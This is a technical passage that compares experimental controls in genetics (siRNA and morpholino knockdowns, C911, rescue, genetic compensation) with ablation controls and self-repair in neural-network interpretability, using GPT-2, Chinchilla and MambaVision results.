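Hall, Keighren and colleagues applied this test to the mouse gene *Azi1* in *Acute Versus Chronic Loss of Mammalian Azi1/Cep131 Results in Distinct Ciliary Phenotypes* (2013). They had used small interfering RNAs (siRNAs), short double-stranded RNAs that trigger RNA interference, to screen 40 genes for a role in forming cilia, the hair-like projections on many cells. siRNAs against *Azi1* cut its protein to 10% of the normal level and halved the share of cells with cilia. Yet cells from mouse embryos without the gene had normal numbers of cilia.

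Either the siRNAs were damaging cilia through some other gene, or the mutant cells had compensated for the loss. Hall and colleagues gave the siRNAs to the mutant cells, and the number of cilia did not change. An off-target effect should have appeared there too, so they concluded that the mutant cells had compensated. This experiment also tested whether the mutant allele had kept some function, because the siRNAs could then have caused a defect. The mutant cells did lose cilia when given siRNAs against *Ift88*, a gene essential for cilia, so the siRNA treatment worked in them.

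The fruit fly gene *pkm* gave the opposite result. Scanlan and Robin (2024), in *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that strong RNA interference against *pkm* killed many flies before adulthood, while null mutants developed normally. They then ran the knockdown in two mutant lines. If the mutants had compensated for the missing gene, the knockdown should have been harmless in them, and more of them should have survived it than flies with the gene.

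Survival did not change significantly. The odds that an adult was a knockdown fly were 1.67 times as high in one mutant line as with the normal gene (97.5% confidence interval 0.94 to 3.0), and 1.02 times as high in the other (0.54 to 1.91). Scanlan and Robin conclude that the defects were probably off-target effects. But the first interval is compatible with a partial improvement, and any difference would have been diluted because only the male offspring lacked the gene entirely.

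After the *Azi1* study, zebrafish researchers used the same test on the gene *egfl7*, and El-Brolosy and Stainier recommend it for telling compensation from side effects. But some mutants complicate the test because they raise the activity of related genes when they break down the faulty RNA, as *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports for *appb*. Stainier and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by editing out only the site where the morpholino binds. The gene then still works and the embryo has no loss to compensate for, so any defect the morpholino causes is a side effect.

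### The same test in a network

The direct counterpart is to ablate a head that has already been ablated. The second ablation replaces the baseline with the same baseline, so nothing changes. Every correctly implemented ablation therefore passes, including a zero ablation whose damage comes mostly from spoofing. The test misses spoofing because it only detects effects that bypass the target, and a baseline's misleading information enters the network through the target.

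The test can still reveal an ablation that changes the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for GPT-2 small. Each head $h$ in a layer computes a vector $z_h$, and the layer combines the 12 vectors using a matrix with one part, $W_h$, for each head:

$$o = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_h z_h$$

Zero-ablating head $k$ means setting $z_k = 0$ before this step. The faulty code instead zeroed the $k$-th slice of $o$. Every coordinate of $o$ can contain contributions from all 12 heads, so the code removed part of each head's output.

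On a task of copying a word from earlier in the text, the faulty scores for the model's 144 heads were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones ($r = 0.057$), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Applying the faulty code after correctly ablating head $k$ would have exposed the error, because the slice would still contain output from the other 11 heads and removing it would change the network's behaviour again.

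*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes a direction linked to capitulation, in which a model gives up an answer, from models where the direction passed a validation check. As a negative control, it also removes the direction from a model where it failed the check. If behaviour changed there too, the procedure would be disturbing models in some general way. This control is only loosely comparable to a null mutant, because the model may have an undetected capitulation mechanism.

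### Scrambled and matched controls

Geneticists often compare an siRNA with a scrambled version, which has the same bases in a different order. The scrambled siRNA no longer matches the target, but it also loses most of the original's side effects, which come mainly from the seed (bases 2 to 8) pairing with many unintended transcripts. Its new seed can cause side effects of its own. *Evaluation of RNAi and CRISPR technologies by large-scale gene expression profiling* examined 48 RNA interference reagents aimed at genes that the cells did not express. Repeats of the same reagent changed gene expression in similar ways, but reagents with different sequences did not.

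Buehler, Chen and Martin (2012), in *C911*, designed a control that keeps an siRNA's side effects but disrupts silencing of its target. They replaced bases 9 to 11 with their complements and left the seed intact. They tested the control on 20 siRNAs that strongly reduced the activity of a reporter gene. Ten appeared to work through their targets and ten through their seeds.

Scrambling removed most or all of the activity of both groups, so it did not distinguish them. The C911 versions of the first ten lost much of their activity, while those of the other ten kept most of it, so this control classified all 20 correctly. Buehler and colleagues had chosen clear cases, and many siRNAs probably act in both ways. They therefore recommend testing whether the control is weaker than the original, rather than whether it has any activity. According to the review *From rules to foundation models*, C911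 controls have shown that many knockdown phenotypes were off-target effects.

The usual network counterpart of a scrambled siRNA is a random direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that ablating a fitted direction reduced a behaviour called derailing from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one half of the experiment, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, but it changed the wording of most responses, so the control intervention did have an effect.

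However, ablating a random direction is a poor control for the size of the change. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random direction carries on average only $1/d$ of an activation's squared length, while a fitted direction can carry far more. Ablating the random direction may therefore disturb the network much less, just as a scrambled siRNA may lack the side effects of the original.

Researchers can instead match controls by size. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds sparse autoencoder features to the control set until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as large as that of the features under study. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), ablating single-token features in Gemma 2 2B did more damage than ablating controls matched for activation size, even among the quarter of features with the weakest activations.

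*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses controls matched for side effects, though it studies adding vectors to activations, not ablation. One set of control vectors changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors did. The real vectors shifted the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the controls had almost no effect on it. These controls resemble C911 more closely than size-matched controls do, because they hold a measured side effect constant.

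### Independent reagents and baselines

If reagents with different sequences have different side effects, a defect that several of them cause probably comes from their shared target. This reasoning failed for *pkm*, probably because the RNA interference constructs shared a side effect. Under the strongest conditions, all three constructs reduced survival, although *pkm* null mutants looked normal. Two of the constructs also produced adults that fell into their food and drowned, and so did a construct against a related gene, *Wall*, whose null mutants also looked normal.

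A different technique also seemed to support the false result. When Scanlan and Robin used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt *pkm* in the flies' body cells, the adults had uncoordinated limbs and drowned. The reason is unclear, but the treatment might have disturbed *nod*, the gene that *pkm* lies inside.

Two total ablations of the same component work like independent reagents. By Li and Janson's argument, any difference in damage between them comes from side effects. We can write each loss gap as the optimal gap plus an excess:

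$$\Delta_1 = \Delta_{\text{opt}} + s_1, \qquad \Delta_2 = \Delta_{\text{opt}} + s_2, \qquad s_1, s_2 \ge 0$$

Subtracting gives $\Delta_1 - \Delta_2 = s_1 - s_2 \le s_1$, so the difference is a lower bound on the side effects of the harsher baseline. If a component has gaps of 9 under zero ablation, 3 under mean ablation and 1 under optimal ablation, roughly the typical ratios on the IOI task, then comparing zero and mean ablation shows that at least 6 of the 9 units under zero ablation are side effects, while the true figure is 8.

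Agreement between baselines is weaker evidence, because both may have the same side effects. In the second toy example, zero and mean ablation both gave a loss of 425, although the optimal loss was 29. Two baselines can also agree because they are nearly the same treatment. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, results with the overall mean agreed closely with results with zero, but the replacement values were only 0.2% as large as the weights they replaced. Li and Subramani's comparison of zeros with position-specific means was a stronger check.

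### Rescue

In a rescue experiment, a geneticist restores the gene's function with a version that the reagent cannot silence. Hall and colleagues used siRNAs that bind to an untranslated part of the *Azi1* transcript, and added a copy of the gene without that part. The share of cells with cilia returned to the control level. Stainier and colleagues recommend repeating a successful rescue with a version that makes no functional product, in case the added material helps for some other reason.

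Restoring a component's full output after an ablation always restores the network's behaviour, because it undoes the ablation, including its side effects. Restoring only part of the output is more informative. For example, adding back the average output $\mu$ after a zero ablation turns it into a mean ablation. The average resembles the non-functional gene product because it carries no information about the particular input. If restoring the average also restores the behaviour, losing that information did not cause the damage.

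### Size-matched nulls in MambaVision

Mean ablation can have side effects too, and some places in a network may be sensitive to any change of a given size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tests this in a family of image classifiers. MambaVision models combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence while updating an internal state.

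If a block's output is $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, mean ablation amounts to adding $-\delta(x)$. Kousar and Zia compared it with two scrambled perturbations of the same size at the same place:

$$\text{shuffled: } a(x) - \Pi\,\delta(x) \qquad\qquad \text{sign-flipped: } a(x) - S\,\delta(x)$$

Here $\Pi$ shuffles the coordinates into a fixed random order, and $S$ flips the signs of a random subset of about half of them. Shuffling can put large values into coordinates that are normally small. Flipping signs avoids this but leaves about half of the perturbation identical to the real one, so it is a weaker control.

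The content effect is the accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real ablation, so a positive value means the real ablation does more damage. Across the 12 blocks of the smallest model, MambaVision-T, and 50,000 images, the average content effect was −0.016 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Sign-flipping gave nearly the same result.

The largest drop in accuracy from ablating a block was 1.13 points, but the shuffled perturbations lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average, so the drop alone doesn't show that this block is the most important. Sensitivity also varied with position. Perturbations of about the same relative size lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 points at a Mamba block. Mamba blocks always come before attention blocks within a stage of the network, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of block type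 and position.

To check that the test could detect a difference, Kousar and Zia also ran it on two image classifiers without Mamba blocks. At some blocks, the real ablation did more damage than the null, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point in Swin-T. The null did more damage at some other blocks in both models. These opposite effects partly cancel in an average, so a small average content effect does not by itself show that individual blocks have no content effect.

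The small effects in MambaVision are also harder to interpret because ablating a single block does little damage in the first place. A block that costs 0.1 points cannot have a content effect of 1 point that favours the null. Kousar and Zia had decided to treat averages within ±0.10 points as equivalent to zero, but the average damage in MambaVision-B, the largest model, was only 0.11 points. They therefore also calculated a content share that scales the effects by the damage:

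$$R^2 = \frac{E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_n}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}$$

The model has $n$ blocks, and $d_b$ is the damage from the real ablation of block $b$. $E_b$ is the block's squared content effect minus the effect's sampling variance, or zero if that difference is negative. $R$ is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage of every block, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

| Model | Average damage (points) | Largest content effect, either direction (points) | Content share $R$ |
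|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

Relative to the damage, content matters about as much in MambaVision as in Swin-T. The main difference is that MambaVision tolerates the loss of any one block. When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type together, the damage was far greater than with the matching nulls.

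A size-matched null resembles C911, but researchers know less about what it preserves. C911 keeps the seed, the known source of most off-target effects. Researchers who use a size-matched null assume that side effects depend on the perturbation's size and position, but later layers also respond to its direction. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffled perturbations caused a 10.1-point drop and the real ablation a drop of only 1.4 points, so the nulls had large side effects of their own.

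Equal damage from an ablation and a null also doesn't prove that the damage has the same cause. The null leaves the block's original output in place and adds a disturbance, while the ablation removes information, so the two could do equal damage at a single block by coincidence. In MambaVision-T, the damage from ablations and nulls also rose and fell together across blocks, with a rank correlation of 0.83, which makes coincidence less likely.

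### Matched heads and a control task

Researchers often compare the effects of ablating selected components with those of ablating random ones, but the random ones may occupy more sensitive positions. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing random layers from a small Qwen model did more damage than removing the same number of layers of one type, partly because some random sets included critical early layers.

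To control for this, Huang also drew comparison heads from the same layers. The model had to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Huang used 100 examples to pick the five heads whose zero ablation most lowered the log-probability of the right word, and another 100 to measure their effect. The separate examples matter because some of the top five out of 144 heads probably scored high by chance.

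On the new examples, ablating one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 nats for heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads matched the chosen five.

This shows that the heads' effect is repeatable and unusually large, but not that it comes from losing what they compute. Heads with a large average output could rank highest because setting them to zero is especially disruptive. Huang did not run mean ablation and acknowledges that the effect could partly come from putting the model in an off-distribution state.

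Huang also used arithmetic as a control task to test whether the heads mattered specifically for copying. The ablations lowered the log-probability by 0.139 nats more on copying than on arithmetic, compared with 0.011 for random heads, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.078$). In a larger run with 500 examples, it shrank to 0.056 nats ($p = 0.274$). The same test did find task-specific heads in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2.

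### Floor and ceiling effects

A control can also fail because the measure has no room to change. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy (a floor effect). If Huang had measured accuracy, no ablation would have appeared to harm arithmetic, and any head that affected copying would have appeared specific to copying.

The model got 99.5% of the copying examples right, and accuracy falls only when another word becomes more probable than the right one. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, a probability of about 0.44. Losing 0.412 nats lowers that to about 0.29, which can still be the highest probability of any word. Huang therefore used log-probabilities to select and test the heads.

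Log-probability is also an imperfect measure, because it changes when a model's confidence changes, even if its ranking of the answers stays the same. In MambaVision, Kousar and Zia found small differences in log-probability between real ablations and nulls, but almost none in the rank of the right answer.

### What each control can exclude

| Control in genetics | Network counterpart | What it can exclude | What it cannot exclude |
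|---|---|---|---|
| reagent in a null mutant | ablating an already ablated component again | an intervention that changes something besides its target | damage from a misleading baseline |
| scrambled reagent | ablating a random direction or component | an effect that any such treatment would have | side effects tied to the size or position of the real target |
| independent reagents | two total ablations with different baselines | loss of information as the cause of any difference between them | side effects that both share |
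| rescue, with a non-functional product as its control | adding back only the average output | loss of input-specific information as the main cause, if behaviour recovers | a misleading average, if behaviour does not recover |
| C911 | size-matched null | size and position as the full explanation, if the real ablation does more damage | a role for the content, if the damage is equal |
| unrelated trait | control task with room to get worse | equal disruption of both tasks | side effects that mainly affect the task under study |

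## What happens when other components take over?

The controls so far guard against ablations that do too much damage. An ablation can also do too little, because other components make up for the loss. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads, which write the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%. That small drop understates how much the heads normally contribute. Geneticists have the same problem with animals that lack a gene but look normal.

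### Why most *egfl7* mutants look normal

The zebrafish gene *egfl7* codes for a protein secreted by the cells that line blood vessels. Knocking the gene down with a morpholino causes severe vessel defects in embryos, but most *egfl7* mutants have minor defects or none. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe a study in which Rossi and colleagues injected the morpholino into the mutants. It caused few or no defects, so toxicity cannot explain the difference. The mutants had instead raised their levels of related proteins called Emilins, while the knockdown embryos had not.

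This is a case of genetic compensation, a change in RNA or protein levels that can make up for the loss of another gene's function. One possible trigger is the loss of the protein itself. For example, the protein RPL22 normally limits the expression of a closely related gene, *Rpl22l1*. Mice without RPL22 express more *Rpl22l1*, and their cells produce proteins normally. If the missing protein is the trigger, a knockdown should have the same effect as a mutation. This is true for some genes, such as the human gene *RBL2*, where both mutations and knockdowns raise the level of the related protein RBL1.

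Both the *egfl7* mutation and the knockdown deplete the protein, but only the mutation raises Emilin levels, so something about the mutation itself must trigger the increase. Geneticists call a change in RNA levels transcriptional adaptation when it results from a mutation rather than from the loss of the gene's function. For instance, mouse cells with a mutated β-actin gene make more γ-actin RNA, and continue to do so after researchers restore β-actin. Zebrafish *vegfaa* mutants make more RNA from the related gene *vegfab*. Blocking the Vegfaa protein with an antimorphic version causes similar defects but does not increase *vegfab* RNA.

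The link seems to be faulty RNA. Many mutations create a premature stop signal, and cells destroy the resulting RNA in a process called nonsense-mediated decay. Zebrafish experiments reviewed by Salanga and Salanga in 2021 suggest that this decay is the trigger. Related genes did not become more active in fish whose mutated gene made no RNA, or in mutants that also had a defect in *upf1*, a gene needed for the decay.

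A geneticist's choice of mutation can therefore affect the result, much as the choice of baseline does in a network. A premature stop signal and a deletion of the whole gene may both leave the animal without the protein, but only the stop signal produces faulty RNA, so the deletion may look more harmful.

To show that a related gene compensates, researchers have to disable it too. Mutants for the gene *bag3* have normal hearts and muscles, and make more RNA from its relative *bag2*. When Diofano and colleagues knocked down *bag2* in these mutants, the mutants developed the defects seen in *bag3* morphants.

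### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small has backup heads because it was trained with dropout. *The Hydra Effect* reports similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

The study compares two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls under resample ablation of the layer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input.

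This happened because later layers changed their outputs. In the clearest examples, an attention layer shortly after the ablated one raised the answer's logit more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The Hydra effect is named after the monster of Greek myth that grows new heads when it loses one, but the more common term now is self-repair.

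The two changes have different implications, as a toy model in the paper makes clear. A component outputs $x$, which equals the input $u$ unless someone ablates it, and the network's output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

With erasure, $f = -x$. With self-repair, $f = 0$ when $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise. Setting $x$ to 0 leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases. But with erasure $y$ is always 0, so the component never affects the output. With self-repair, the component supplies the whole output before the ablation, and $f$ supplies it afterwards.

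### Removing the name movers and their backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures self-repair on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using zero ablation and the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues identified. The intact model's logit difference averages 2.57 on the prompts tested.

| Heads removed | Drops from removing each head alone, summed | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
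| eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone reduces the logit difference by just over a tenth, but removing both reduces it by half. This combined drop is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven individual drops and 2.2 times the sum of the two group drops.

Removing the name movers eliminates their direct contribution of 2.52 to the logit difference. The backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, which replaces less than half of the loss. The combined direct contribution of the other 133 heads rises by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which normally lower the score of the right name, probably account for part of this second increase. If so, GPT-2 small repairs itself in the same two ways as Chinchilla, with some components adding more and others subtracting less.

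To test whether the backups' response matters, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

Some apparent repair happens without any head responding. A normalisation step rescales the residual stream to a standard size before later components read it. Removing a large contribution can shrink the stream, and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains. When the researchers kept the scale fixed, the backups still showed about 80% of their increase in importance, so rescaling explains only a small part of the increase.

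### Conditional co-ablation

Ablating heads one at a time cannot reveal a perfect backup. Suppose that $q$ is 1 while the name movers work and 0 when they are gone, that a backup head outputs $b = 1$ unless someone ablates it, and that the score of the right answer is

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

While $q = 1$, the score is 1 whatever $b$ is, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $b$, $1 - q$, is zero. A head unrelated to the task would give the same measurements. The measurements for the backup and the unrelated head differ only once $q$ is 0.

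Conditional co-ablation therefore measures each head's effect twice, with the name movers in place and with them removed, and ranks the heads by the increase:

$$\text{score}(u) = E\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - E\big(z - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z$ is the intact model's logits, and a subscript lists the removed heads, where $S$ is the three name movers and $u$ is the head under test. $E$ is the variance of the logit changes across all possible next tokens, averaged over prompts. The variance is weighted by the intact model's probabilities, so changes to tokens it would almost never output count for little.

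This ranking placed a true backup above another head with probability 0.941 (the ROC-AUC). The best standard method for scoring a head's importance in the intact model, which estimates effects from gradients, reached 0.665. Measuring the heads only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, lower than the ranking's score because heads that matter in both conditions also rank high. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the model about as much, the probability fell to about 0.40, which is below chance. The method therefore finds the backups only when the name movers are the heads removed.

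Even so, the top eight heads in the ranking included only four of the eight known backups. The method also requires the researcher to know which primary heads to remove. Two measurements that need no ablation did about as well on this task. One is how closely the size of a head's output varies with the size of the name movers' outputs, which scored 0.93. The other is how strongly the head attends to the right name, which scored 0.96.

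The advantage of conditional co-ablation over single ablation is less clear in other models. In eight of them, the researchers removed four induction heads, which help continue repeated sequences, and then ten more heads chosen by various methods. Heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more additional damage than random heads in all eight models, but in three of them, heads chosen by single ablation did even more.

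### Patching the clean run and the corrupted run

Conditional co-ablation changes the rest of the network by removing heads. Researchers can also change the rest of the network by running it on a different input. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) use this second method to show that two common experiments measure different quantities.

Both experiments are forms of patching, in which a researcher inserts a component's output from one input into a run on another. Let $x$ be the clean input, such as the sentence about Mary and John, and $x'$ the corrupted one, with three unrelated names. Let $Y(x, x')$ be the logit difference when the component's output comes from $x'$ and the rest of the network runs on $x$. Noising, which is the same as counterfactual ablation, puts the corrupted output into the clean run. Denoising puts the clean output into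 the corrupted run. Their effects are

$$N = Y(x, x) - Y(x, x'), \qquad D = Y(x', x) - Y(x', x')$$

and the difference between them is the interaction:

$$I = N - D = Y(x, x) - Y(x, x') - Y(x', x) + Y(x', x')$$

$I$ would be zero if the component's effect did not depend on what the rest of the network was doing. In GPT-2 small, $I$ is often larger than one of the two effects.

| Head | Role | Denoising, $D$ | Noising, $N$ | Interaction, $I$ |
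|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 5.5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 8.6 | steers the name movers away from the repeated name | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 10.7 | lowers the score of the name it attends to | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

In the corrupted run, no other head promotes "Mary", so restoring head 9.9's output has the largest effect of any head. In the clean run, other heads can still produce the answer without 9.9, so removing it has only the twelfth-largest effect. Removing head 9.6 from the clean run even improves the answer, although it is a name mover.

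Head 5.5 shows the opposite pattern because it belongs to a chain of heads. Noising any one of them disrupts the whole chain, but denoising one has no effect while the others are still corrupted. Neither method alone is enough to measure a head's importance, since denoising would miss most of the heads that detect the repeated name and noising would underrate the name movers.

### Why distance matters

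Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive how large the interaction can be. Consider the point where the component adds its output to the residual stream. Let $z'$ be the stream at this point in the corrupted run. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and $\delta_B$ the difference in everything else that arrives there. If $\Psi$ is the function that turns the stream into the logit difference, then

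$$I = \Psi(z' + \delta_M + \delta_B) - \Psi(z' + \delta_M) - \Psi(z' + \delta_B) + \Psi(z')$$

If $\Psi$ is linear, the terms cancel and the interaction is zero. If it is curved, they generally don't. For example, with a stream that is a single number, $z' = 0$ and $\Psi(z) = z^2$, the interaction is $2\,\delta_M\,\delta_B$. In general,

$$|I| \le \kappa\, \lVert\delta_M\rVert\, \lVert\delta_B\rVert$$

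where $\kappa$ is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ (the largest norm of its matrix of second derivatives) in the region between the four runs. This is only an upper limit. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the outputs of six IOI heads gradually from their original values to their replacements, the interaction did grow roughly in proportion to the distance.

They also ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising, and correlated the two rankings.

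| Task | How the corrupted input differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| subject–verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | the names are swapped | 0.919 |
| predicting a year later than a given one | the given year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In larger models, the correlation was sometimes even lower, at 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

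The closest possible input is not always the best choice. With swapped names, noising would leave all four induction heads in the IOI circuit out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated. A sentence with swapped names still repeats a name, so the replacement probably preserves much of what these heads contribute.

In counterfactual and resample ablation, a component's score can therefore include more of the rest of the network's effects when the replacement comes from a more distant input. Such an input usually increases both $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. Doubling both quadruples the limit on the interaction, but if the later layers were close to linear, the component's own effect would only double.

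This doesn't extend directly to zero and mean ablation. No input normally produces an all-zero or average output, so there is no corrupted run to compare with, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues leave the interaction undefined for mean ablation. But curvature also matters more the further a constant is from the original output, and it depends on what the other components contribute. Mean ablation moves an output the least on average, so we should expect it to mix in the least of their contribution. This fits the earlier finding that single ablation identifies backup heads best with means and worst with zeros, but eight heads in one model are not much evidence.

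### Which heads depend on which

A single head's interaction shows that the head's effect depends on the rest of the network, but not which part it depends on. To find this out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how a head's noising effect changes when other heads are ablated.

This shows that the backup heads are a mixed group. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight behave like name movers, but removing the name movers changed the effects of three of these four, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, by no more than 0.02. Head 9.0 could not have changed its output, because none of the removed heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) is in an earlier layer. The effect of head 10.2, which attends to both names equally, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Two other heads went from harming the task to helping it: 11.2 (from −0.36 to 0.24) and 10.7 (from −1.25 to 0.27).

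Other components can also make the damage worse. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help while the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

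### Apparent repair without a repair mechanism

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, constructs networks that do fine without a component that can change their answer, even though nothing else in the network responds to the ablation. This combination of results therefore does not prove that another component has taken over.

In the simplest version, two components each add a number to a score. The network outputs A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. On one input, each component contributes 1, for a score of 2. On the other input, each contributes −0.5, for a score of −1.

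Suppose the network is processing the second input. Patching in one component's output from the first input replaces −0.5 with 1, which raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer to A. Removing the component instead changes the score to −0.5, so the answer is still B. The same is true of the other component. Each component outputs −0.5 on this input whether or not the other is present, so neither is a backup for the other, even though the results look like those from a pair of backups.

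Khemais ablates components by editing their weights, which for a single component has exactly the same effect as changing its output. The simple model's assumption that removing one component leaves the others unchanged is less realistic. In a transformer, an MLP block usually receives the output of the heads in its own layer, so removing a head changes what the block computes. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, Khemais found that the simple model predicted the effects of ablation less accurately when this interaction was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83 across 39 ablations).

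The evidence for real self-repair is stronger on the IOI task than in Khemais's example. Ablating the components together on the IOI task damages the logit difference by more than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone, whereas the score changes in the example are additive and just don't show in the answer. The best evidence is that the backups' outputs change after the ablation and that preventing this change does further damage.

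Researchers who measure only accuracy can run into the same threshold effect. A model that classifies an image by a wide margin may still classify it correctly after losing either of two blocks, but not after losing both, even if the blocks don't interact. This complicates a result from MambaVision, where Kousar and Zia found that removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together. In the smallest model, removing the six attention blocks one at a time lowered accuracy by a total of about 3.0 points, while removing them together lowered it by 20.6.

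Size-matched nulls, which are subject to the same threshold, also did more damage together than separately, but only 1.4 to 2.5 times as much. Kousar and Zia made these nulls by applying the same scrambling to every perturbation within a stage, so the nulls still added up in the residual stream as the real perturbations do. Much of the extra damage from the real perturbations therefore depends on what the blocks compute. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining blocks respond to a loss or were already doing overlapping work.

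In the smallest model, removing two blocks together did significantly more damage than removing them separately for nine of 66 pairs, all of them pairs of the same type of block. But when Kousar and Zia ran the nulls on the four strongest pairs, the nulls reproduced nearly all of the extra damage in three of them. The blocks in those three pairs appeared to back each other up mostly because removing them disturbed the stream in similar directions.

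### Immediate responses and slow ones

Compensation in an embryo takes time because cells have to make more RNA and protein. According to Salanga and Salanga, zebrafish with a mutation in *nid1a* are shorter than normal for the first three days, then catch up over the next two as related genes make up for the loss. Zebrafish whose *nid1a* is knocked down with a morpholino stay short.

A trained network cannot adapt in a comparable way, because its weights stay fixed from one forward pass to the next. It has no equivalent of raising a spare gene's expression. A backup head responds within the same pass, because the ablation changes the residual stream it receives, which changes its output. Only components downstream of the ablation can respond like this, and any spare capacity they have must already exist from training. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that training sometimes breaks components,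 which would favour networks that can tolerate the loss.

The trigger also differs. In transcriptional adaptation, cells respond to faulty RNA, regardless of what the protein does. In a network, later heads can respond only to the inserted value and its effects, so compensation may depend on the baseline. *Causal scrubbing* describes an extreme hypothetical case, a network trained with dropout in which zeroing a module triggers a switch to its backup but resampling it does not. RPL22 is a closer genetic parallel. When the RPL22 protein is lost, a related gene becomes more active because the protein no longer represses it, though the cell still has to make new protein.

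Interpretability researchers can block compensation more precisely than geneticists can, because they can hold a backup head at exactly the output it had before the ablation. Diofano and colleagues could only knock down *bag2* in the *bag3* mutants, not hold it at its normal level, so some of the defects may have come from losing *bag2*'s normal function.

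## What does turning a component down show that removing it does not?

A full ablation measures the network's behaviour at a single point, with the component's output completely replaced. If a researcher moves the output only part of the way to the baseline, the measurements also show how the behaviour changes along the way. For a removal strength α, the output becomes

$$a_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)\,a(x) + \alpha\, b$$

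At α = 0.5, for example, the output is halfway between its own value and the baseline $b$.

### Halfway to what?

Multiplying an output by one half may look like a way to avoid choosing a baseline, but it is the same as moving halfway to zero. Shrinking towards zero and shrinking towards the mean are different experiments. If $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, they give

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\delta(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu + (1-\alpha)\,\delta(x)$$

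Both reduce the deviation by the same amount, but only the first reduces the average.

The earlier toy component outputs 9 or 11. Its readout returns any value of 8 or more unchanged and returns 30 for anything lower.

| α | Values when shrinking to zero | Loss | Values when shrinking to the mean | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 11 | 0 | 9, 11 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8.1, 9.9 | 1.01 | 9.1, 10.9 | 0.01 |
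| 0.2 | 7.2, 8.8 | 223 | 9.2, 10.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 4.5, 5.5 | 401 | 9.5, 10.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 401 | 10, 10 | 1 |

Moving a tenth of the way to zero does as much damage as moving all the way to the mean. Once α passes 0.27, both values are below 8, and shrinking them further changes nothing.

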